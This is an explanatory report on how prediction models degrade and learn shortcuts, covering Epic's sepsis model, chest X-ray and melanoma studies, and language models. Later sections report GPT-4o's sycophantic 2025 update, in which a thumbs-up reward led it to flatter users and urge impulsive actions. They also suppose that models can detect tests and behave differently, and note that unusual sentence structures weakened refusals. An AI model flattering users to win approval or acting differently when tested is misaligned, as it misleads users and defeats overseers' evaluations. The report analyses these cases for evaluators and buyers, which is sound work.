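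Whether a model appears to get worse over time depends heavily on the measure used. In the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, calibration got worse in all 11 that examined it, while the ability to rank patients clearly got worse in only 3 of 12.

Both percentages should be read with caution. The review included only studies that had tried to correct for drift, which researchers usually do only when drift is a problem. The studies also had no agreed threshold for how large a drop counts as deterioration. The three studies that found worse ranking all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, as the STAT and MIT experiment did. The other nine each drew on several centres, and none found a clear loss. Much of the evidence for dramatic drops in AUC therefore comes from a single hospital, which had changed its record system.

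Calibration is the more fragile of the two because it depends on how common the outcome is. If better care halves everyone's risk of dying, halving the predictions can correct them without changing the model. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment recalibration.

In five of the reviewed studies, retraining improved calibration, but often by no more than recalibration did. Recalibration often failed to improve the ranking, because rescaling every score does not change their order. One research group designed a procedure that compares the options, including doing nothing, and picks the simplest one that performs about as well as the rest.

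The right data for retraining also depend on the cause of the drift. The intensive-care model's performance recovered after retraining on records from the previous year, which were in the new format. But in simulations of feedback, retraining on all available data gave better protection, perhaps because the older cases dated from before anyone acted on the model's output. A vendor's promise to retrain its model every quarter therefore tells a buyer very little unless the vendor also explains which records it will use and what it will compare the retrained model with.

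### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is probably the most widely cited example of drift, but accounts of it have confused two separate events at the University of Michigan, only one of which was related to the pandemic.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's internal documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

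Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the model at Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis.

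Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said that they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check a wide range of patients, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

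The number 183 is the researchers' own count of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics in time. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient found. The argument about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of the cases, would miss more. Changing the threshold also cannot raise the AUC of 0.63.

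Epic's better defence was that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, so both AUCs could be correct, each under its own definition. One of the Michigan researchers said, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but he considered its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

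The other event came in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it.

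Part of that rise came from a change in the mix of patients. With planned operations cancelled, the number of patients in the hospital fell by 35%, and those who remained were sicker on average. But even if every patient with an alert had stayed and only the others had gone home, the share of patients with alerts would have reached only 14%. The number of alerts per day also rose, by 43%.

These counts don't show whether the model had become less accurate, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts spurious, which is a plausible clinical judgement, but it gives no accuracy figures for those weeks. Pausing the alerts made sense either way, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

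Many accounts merge the two events. For example, Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the pandemic explanation to the researchers who found that the model missed two thirds of cases. Those researchers' data end in October 2019, before the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't have caused the misses.

The distinction matters because if a model has drifted, the hospital can look for what changed, and correcting it may restore the earlier performance. At Michigan there may have been no good performance to restore. The hospital's patients may have differed from those at Epic's three sites, or the model may have become outdated between 2015 and 2018. Without a test at Michigan from around the time of launch, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

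Later research makes it less likely that the first version ever gave good early warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians' existing suspicion of infection.

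Other hospitals also had mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first version silently at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The studies define sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that performance depended more on the hospital than on the year.

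Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared. It is a different type of model that uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records.

In the 2026 validation, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters, the new version reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the old one at all four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

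The new version still has serious limits. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works at a hospital that installs it as delivered.

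Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

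## How does a model come to rely on a signal that has nothing to do with the task?

Some of the apparent accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model came from the antibiotics among its inputs, though its training had worked normally. Patients on antibiotics had sepsis more often in the records, and training uses any pattern that brings a model's outputs closer to the recorded answers.

### Training rewards any pattern that lowers the error

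Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its average error over the training cases. For an X-ray model, the calculation uses the pixels, the model's outputs and the correct answers. Nothing in it represents what a lung is or why a particular pixel is bright.

Suppose a developer has 500 chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 500 of healthy people. Staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and this scanner prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. A model that uses only the mark, labelling marked images as pneumonia and the rest as healthy, gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, an accuracy of 90%. It is wrong about the 50 pneumonia images without the mark and the 50 healthy images with it.

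The developer then sells the model to a hospital that uses portable scanners for all its patients, 10% of whom have pneumonia. Every image has the mark, so the model labels every image as pneumonia and is correct only for the 10% of patients who have it.

| Group | Images in the original data | Images per 1,000 at the new hospital | Mark-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, mark | 450 | 100 | Right |
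| Pneumonia, no mark | 50 | 0 | Wrong |
| Healthy, mark | 50 | 900 | Wrong |
| Healthy, no mark | 450 | 0 | Right |

Suppose a shadow on the lungs is visible in 80% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the healthy ones, with or without the mark. A model that uses only the shadow is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for one that uses only the mark. On the original 1,000 images, using both signals is no more accurate than using the mark alone, because the mark is the better guide whenever they disagree. For example, 130 images have the mark but no shadow, and 90 of those come from patients with pneumonia, so "pneumonia" is still the better guess. Even a model that detected both signals perfectly would therefore make at least the same 100 mistakes.

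Neural networks also tend to rely on simple patterns, such as a background, rather than complicated ones, even when both predict the answer equally well. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes this as "simplicity bias". A mark that is always in the same corner of the image is a much simpler pattern than a faint shadow that could be anywhere in either lung.

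### A network that could recognise the hospital

Real X-rays contain many such marks, and some are invisible to the people who work with the images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of care providers in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

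The first figure was inflated because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and the labelling there also counted reports in which a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers got an AUC of 0.861 just by ranking patients by hospital, without using the images. That ranking is useless within either hospital, because every patient there gets the same score. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

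To test whether an X-ray shows which hospital it came from, the researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. The researchers found this clue when they analysed the hospital network, although Ye and colleagues describe the pneumonia model as the one that relied on the tokens. Covering the tokens would not have hidden much, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

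A network that can identify a patient's hospital may not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
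|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. A buyer who chose by the developer's test score would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana out of the five. In the TableShift benchmark, by contrast, tabular models that did better on data like their training data generally also did better on shifted data. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each of its AUCs could be off by about 0.1, but the gap between the first two test results in the top row is much larger than that.

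Building a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers realised this only after going through images by hand.

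### Tests that can expose a shortcut

The most direct test is to change only the suspected signal. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They photographed 130 moles and similar growths, drew on the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, photographed them again, and then cropped the ink out of the pictures.

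| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless growths flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The growths were the same each time, so the ink very likely caused the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because much of the harm came from scores rising past a fixed threshold. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas had ink around them more often than harmless moles did in the training images. This is plausible, but they did not check it. The cropped images also gave fewer false alarms than the untouched ones. Something else in the surrounding skin may have been raising the scores, or the closer view may have helped.

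Finlayson and colleagues point out that dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark moles at different rates or in different ways, so the same product could perform very differently for a buyer depending on which of them takes the photographs.

Some signals can't be erased from an image. Nobody can retake last year's X-ray on another scanner, and the pneumonia study suggests that traces of the hospital can be spread over most of an image. The alternative is to choose test cases so that the signal is equally common among ill and healthy patients. In the invented example, this means taking 50 images from each of the four groups. Half of the marked images and half of the unmarked ones then show pneumonia, so the mark-only model's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%.

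Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used this kind of matching to test a network that looked for broken hips in X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they picked an image without one from a patient who matched the first on certain factors. They then repeated the test, matching on more factors each time.

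| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, urgency and other hospital details | 0.52 |

Once the patients and their handling were alike, the network could not distinguish broken hips from sound ones (the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58). A developer who had matched only on age and sex, as a fairness check might, would have found nothing wrong. People often cite the study as a warning about scanners, but its last step matched on many hospital details at once, so it doesn't show how much the scanner alone contributed.

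The network was also weak. The researchers had simplified it to save time, shrunk the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, and trained it on only 572 images with fractures. They think this small number may be one reason it relied on other signals. They ran the same kind of test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and other researchers had built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. It also had twice as many training images, a larger share of fractures and more carefully checked labels, so we can't tell which of these differences protected it. The Australian data included fewer details to match on, so this result is a little less reassuring.

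A developer can also keep the original test set and report the score for each group separately. The mark-only model's 90% accuracy then becomes 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. Researchers call the lowest score the worst-group result. But the groups that break a pattern are small almost by definition, so a few errors can change their scores a lot.

The easiest check is to try to predict the answer from the suspected signal alone, without using the model. Zech and colleagues did this when they ranked patients by hospital. In the hip study, a simple model given only hospital details, with no X-rays, reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the network using the images on the full test set. A hospital analyst could run the same kind of check in an afternoon. If the name of the department predicts the diagnosis nearly as well as the product does, the product's score is poor evidence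 that it detects the condition from the images. Proving that the product uses the department requires one of the other tests.

All these tests require somebody to name the signal first, and most also require the records to contain it. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, did point to the ink in the melanoma study. But Zech and colleagues call such methods inexact, and the melanoma result does not show whether they help people find a shortcut that nobody suspected. Knowledge of the workplace may be more useful, because a radiographer knows which patients get the portable scanner and a developer with a folder of images may not.

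### When is a signal spurious?

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, give good reason to doubt that a medical model should use only medical facts about the patient. They tried to predict which patients would be alive three years later from the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of laboratory test, they compared a model that used the test's result with one that used its timing instead (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of that type). Both models also used the patient's age, sex and race.

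Among the 174 types of test where either kind of information helped, timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118, or 68%. (Finlayson and colleagues put this at up to 86%, but that figure is the share of tests for which the mere existence of an order was linked to survival.)

White blood cell counts show how this can happen. Patients with a normal count at 4 in the morning were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count at 4 in the afternoon (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of a test can help predict survival.

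Agniel and colleagues argue that such effects shouldn't be treated as noise. The hour of the test reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, which the record often doesn't contain in any other form. The hour can therefore be a useful signal even though it has no effect on the patient's health. Doctors likewise use a high white cell count as a sign of bacterial infection because it is quicker to measure than the bacteria, although it doesn't cause the infection. Rejecting every non-causal signal as spurious would rule out much of ordinary diagnosis.

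Ye and colleagues begin with the statistical definition of spurious correlations, "correlations that do not imply causation", but they also call these features spurious because their link to the answer tends to change when the data shift. The second idea is more useful to a reviewer, who can ask whether the link will last. For the timing of blood tests, it will last as long as the hospital's habits do. Agniel and colleagues accept that a model built on timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that it would need updating there. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, a hospital starts ordering certain tests routinely, as part of a standard bundle. A model that treats those orders as a sign that clinicians are worried may then give patients higher risk scores although nobody has become sicker.

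A signal can be stable across hospitals and still mislead a model. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung, by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays that show the condition therefore also show a tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see. Such a model could do well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere use chest tubes. But it would miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department with a pneumothorax and no tube, the kind of patient a warning would help. External validation on ordinary hospital images would not catch this failure, so someone has to notice that the tube comes after the diagnosis.

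What the user already knows matters too. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system that works alone can benefit from picking up a patient's age or the urgency of the order from the image, whether or not anyone knows it is doing so. But when a system advises a radiologist, the radiologist already knows, for example, that the patient is elderly and fell yesterday. If the model's score rests partly on the same facts, and the radiologist treats it as new evidence from the bone, the radiologist will count those facts twice.

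The researchers simulated this by combining the network's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The loss is small, but AUC does not measure the more obvious danger of counting evidence twice, which is that the radiologist becomes too sure.

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Badgeley and colleagues mention earlier research on software that inferred people's gender from photographs of the area around the eye, partly by using the fact that women wear more mascara. This might not matter to an advertiser who wants a rough count of the men and women in an audience, but it should matter to an organisation that uses the software to check identities, because the software would be more likely to misclassify women without make-up and men with it.

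Sometimes a developer can't tell from the training data whether a signal will stay reliable in a new setting. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a model that learns from the general population that obesity predicts heart disease. The model may do badly at a rehabilitation centre full of former smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. If the training records don't mention smoking, analysing them won't reveal the problem, but a nurse at the centre could probably have predicted it.

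### What training methods can do about shortcuts

Ordinary training minimises the average error across all cases. Ye and colleagues describe a remedy from 2019, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which sorts the training cases into groups and reduces the error in whichever group has the largest. In the invented example, the model that reads only the mark is right in 0% of cases in its worst group, while the model that reads only the shadow is right in 80% of cases in all four groups, so Group DRO would favour the shadow-only model.

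The change lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on images like the developer's own, but raises it from 10% to 80% at the hospital where every image has the mark. A committee that compared the two models on the developer's test set would choose the wrong one, and a vendor that had made the change would have to explain why its accuracy was lower.

The method also requires knowing which images have the mark, so somebody must already have found the shortcut. Ye and colleagues list many ways around this as of early 2024. Some methods infer the groups from the data or from a small number of labelled cases, and others create altered copies of the training cases in which the pattern no longer holds. The list doesn't show that any of these methods works reliably, and the TableShift results for methods designed to withstand shift were discouraging.

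In 2020, Srivastava and colleagues turned to people for common-sense knowledge that the training data lacked. They showed training cases to online crowd workers and asked what else might explain each case's answer. For an underweight patient with heart disease, someone might suggest smoking. The researchers then trained a model to do well even if the mix of these suggested reasons changed. The method produced modest gains, improving results by 1.5% to 5% in an experiment on records of stops by New York City police, where location was the confounding factor, and by 5% to 10% on rotated handwritten digits.

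Developers can often do as much by choosing their data better. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained by an ordinary method on data from two hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia did best on the Indiana X-rays. Its AUC was 0.732, against 0.641 to 0.703 for the others, though Indiana had so few cases that the ranking is uncertain. The researchers could balance the hospitals because they knew where each X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was there. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the largest public collections of medical images in 2019 didn't record which scanner had taken each picture, so developers who relied on them couldn't balance the data by scanner or test whether the scanner affected the results.

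## Do general-purpose language models fail in the same ways?

Large language models, which underlie products such as chatbots and coding assistants, can rely on shortcuts and meet unfamiliar cases, like any other model. Developers train these neural networks on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to produce answers that people or scoring programs rate highly. A hospital buying a pneumonia model can ask which hospitals supplied the X-rays, but the buyer of a product built on a large language model seldom gets a comparable answer. The model may also change after purchase, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge.

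### A product without a fixed task

The developers of the best-known models disclose little about their training text, so a reviewer can't compare that text with the organisation's own cases. Outside researchers have the same problem. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found signs of a shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-4o but couldn't confirm the cause because they didn't know whether OpenAI had trained the model on the relevant dataset.

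A sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, and hospital records eventually show whether it was right. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They could ask it anything, so no single accuracy figure can describe its performance. Buyers have to choose the tasks that matter to them and decide what counts as a correct answer.

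A model can also give different answers to the same question. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's Claude models calculate a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. If a model gives a wrong drug dose in 10% of its replies, a reviewer who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 35%.

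The developer can retrain the model, the vendor can change the default settings or the system prompt (standing instructions that the software sends to the model along with the user's message), and the buyer can add its own instructions and documents. A test result applies only to the combination of model, settings, instructions and documents that was tested, so a hospital that adds a paragraph of house rules after the test is using an untested combination.

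### New questions, old facts and new versions

Suppose a council runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. After a rent rise, people start asking it about eviction. The software is the same, but the mix of questions has changed, which is covariate shift. The use of ChatGPT shifted in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and hadn't made a main focus of its safety work.

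Next, the government raises the income limit for the benefit. Residents ask the same question, but the correct answer has changed. This is concept shift. The model learned from text collected up to a certain date, so it may keep giving the old limit. The vendor can let the software look up documents, but this helps only if somebody keeps them current and the software finds the right one.

Then the vendor switches to a newer model. People often call the resulting change "drift" too, although the questions and their correct answers are the same as before. The council's earlier test results now apply to a product it no longer uses.

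Fixing one of these problems can cause another. OpenAI tried to use fresher data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the update also changed how the model treated people.

### Updates and faults in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI finished releasing that update on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's usual tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results. Within two days, user feedback and other early signals showed that something was wrong, and OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

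OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreeable answers as well as good ones, so a model can earn approval by agreeing. The trial had the same weakness, since asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it is too agreeable.

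Anthropic blamed the next case on the infrastructure that runs its models. From 5 August 2025, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers then raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

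Users reported the decline in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A buyer who tested the model through one supplier and then bought it through another could have got noticeably different results.

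When people suspect that a model has got worse, investigators don't always find one clear fault. In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, looked for the cause of a suspected decline. They reported no conclusive large problem and blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

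In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for about six weeks that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three product changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights (the internal numbers set in training) stayed the same.

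| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default "effort" lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| After an idle hour, software deleted earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately, after tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The instruction about short replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only after the complaints, when it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3%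 drop.

Here too, users reported the problems first, and Anthropic's staff could not initially reproduce them. According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Unwanted behaviour can also persist from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. During the investigation, a safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked for a count. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

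A later analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the setting, probably partly because OpenAI used model-written answers as training material. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so that model had the habit too. Mentions of goblins are easy to spot and mostly do no harm. A tendency to recommend slightly too many medical scans could spread in the same way, and users would be much less likely to notice it.

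All these accounts come from the companies responsible, and most cover problems that users were already complaining about, so we can't use them to estimate how often an update makes a product worse. Even with very large numbers of users, the companies sometimes took weeks to tell a real decline from ordinary complaints. An insurer with 30 staff using a claims tool built on the same models would have far fewer complaints to judge by.

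### When tests and real use differ

Anthropic's staff were using a slightly different version of Claude Code from the one its customers had, which was part of the trouble. An internal experiment and a change in how the software displayed the model's reasoning both made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. The bug also appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for more than an hour, so a short test would miss it. Anthropic has said more of its staff will now use the exact public version.

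A language model might also detect that it is being tested. Test questions are often recognizable because they are tidy and self-contained, involve invented people, and may ask for a single letter as the answer. A model whose training text included many exams and safety tests could learn to behave differently when these signs appear, for example by responding more cautiously than it would to an ordinary request.

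A model's input includes any signs that it is being tested, so testing itself creates a distribution shift. The model can respond to these signs without any intention to deceive, just as a network can use the mark in the corner of an X-ray without intending to cheat. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help, because they share the same signs. A buyer can reduce the problem by sending real past requests, with their typing errors and missing details, through the interface that its staff will use.

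OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o episode is that its tests didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the model detected the tests and behaved differently as a result, so the episode isn't evidence of this effect.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

In text, the order of nouns and verbs can be a misleading signal. Shaib and colleagues tested whether language models link sentence structure to subject area, so that a question's grammar can override its meaning. In their main example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar structure.

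For a controlled experiment, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia and wrote each kind of fact in its own sentence structure. One structure always linked places to countries, for example, and another always linked creative works to genres. The wording said only that the two things were associated, so it gave no other clue to the subject. They gave OLMo 2, a family of models with openly documented training data, extra training on 21,606 such examples. Then they tested the models with the usual structure for each kind of fact and with a structure borrowed from another subject. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights:

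| Wording of the test | Usual structure | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced with synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced with opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same structure | 13% | 24% |
| Reworded with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

With the training wording, the borrowed structure lowered the largest model's accuracy by 54 percentage points, compared with 51 for the smallest model and 41 for the middle one. The row for opposites is the most worrying, because the model gave the same answer 93% of the time even though the meaning had changed. But it mostly failed with random words, so it wasn't relying on structure alone. The experiment also linked structure to subject much more closely than ordinary writing does, so its figures don't predict how large the problem would be in a commercial product.

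The researchers then tested existing models without retraining them. On one task, judging whether short messages were positive or negative, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with synonyms of familiar phrasings and 36% with synonyms of unfamiliar ones. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model scored 85% and 48%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

The definition of "familiar" weakens this part of the study. Shaib and colleagues counted a phrasing as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A phrasing that produced a wrong answer will probably produce another after one or two words change, so some of the gap was built into the definition. They describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because the training data is undisclosed. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In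 a separate test, they found that unfamiliar sentence structures sometimes weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Wrong answers that look certain

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Common defences look for signs of uncertainty, for example by measuring how probable each word was, or by asking the same question several times and distrusting answers that vary. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these defences work badly when the model used a shortcut to produce its answer.

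The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of some of them. They controlled how strongly surnames predicted the attributes. At a strength of 0, the surname carried no information about an attribute. At 0.9, it determined the attribute 90% of the time, and the attribute was otherwise random. Some detection methods worked well at 0, but most failed at 0.9.

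Suppose nearly everyone called Petrov in the training text was born in Kazan. If someone asks where an unfamiliar Petrov was born, the model can give "Kazan" a very high probability, and it will repeat that answer however often someone asks. Its confidence comes from the surname, and it has no information about this person.

The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As the surname link grew stronger, the models gave that reply less often and became worse at recalling facts about people they had learned about.

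Wang and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave in the same way by asking them a set of short factual questions, ten times each. They couldn't measure the strength of a spurious correlation directly, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, rated themselves as more confident and gave more consistent answers. The researchers could test the full range of detection methods only on two smaller open models. On the questions with the most overlap, most of the methods were barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

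Two things often appear together in Wikipedia because they really are related, so overlap there is a rough substitute, and the evidence from commercial models is weaker than the evidence from the invented people. Still, a vendor that promises to flag uncertain answers may catch only the errors that look uncertain.

### Finding shortcuts in text

Most tests for shortcuts require someone to name the suspicious signal first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. A language model reads sample texts and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". Each pattern is written as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict the category in two separate parts of the data.

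To test whether the classifier actually uses a pattern, the researchers have another language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct category, and a third model checks the edits. If the classifier's output moves in the expected direction, the researchers conclude that it was relying on the pattern.

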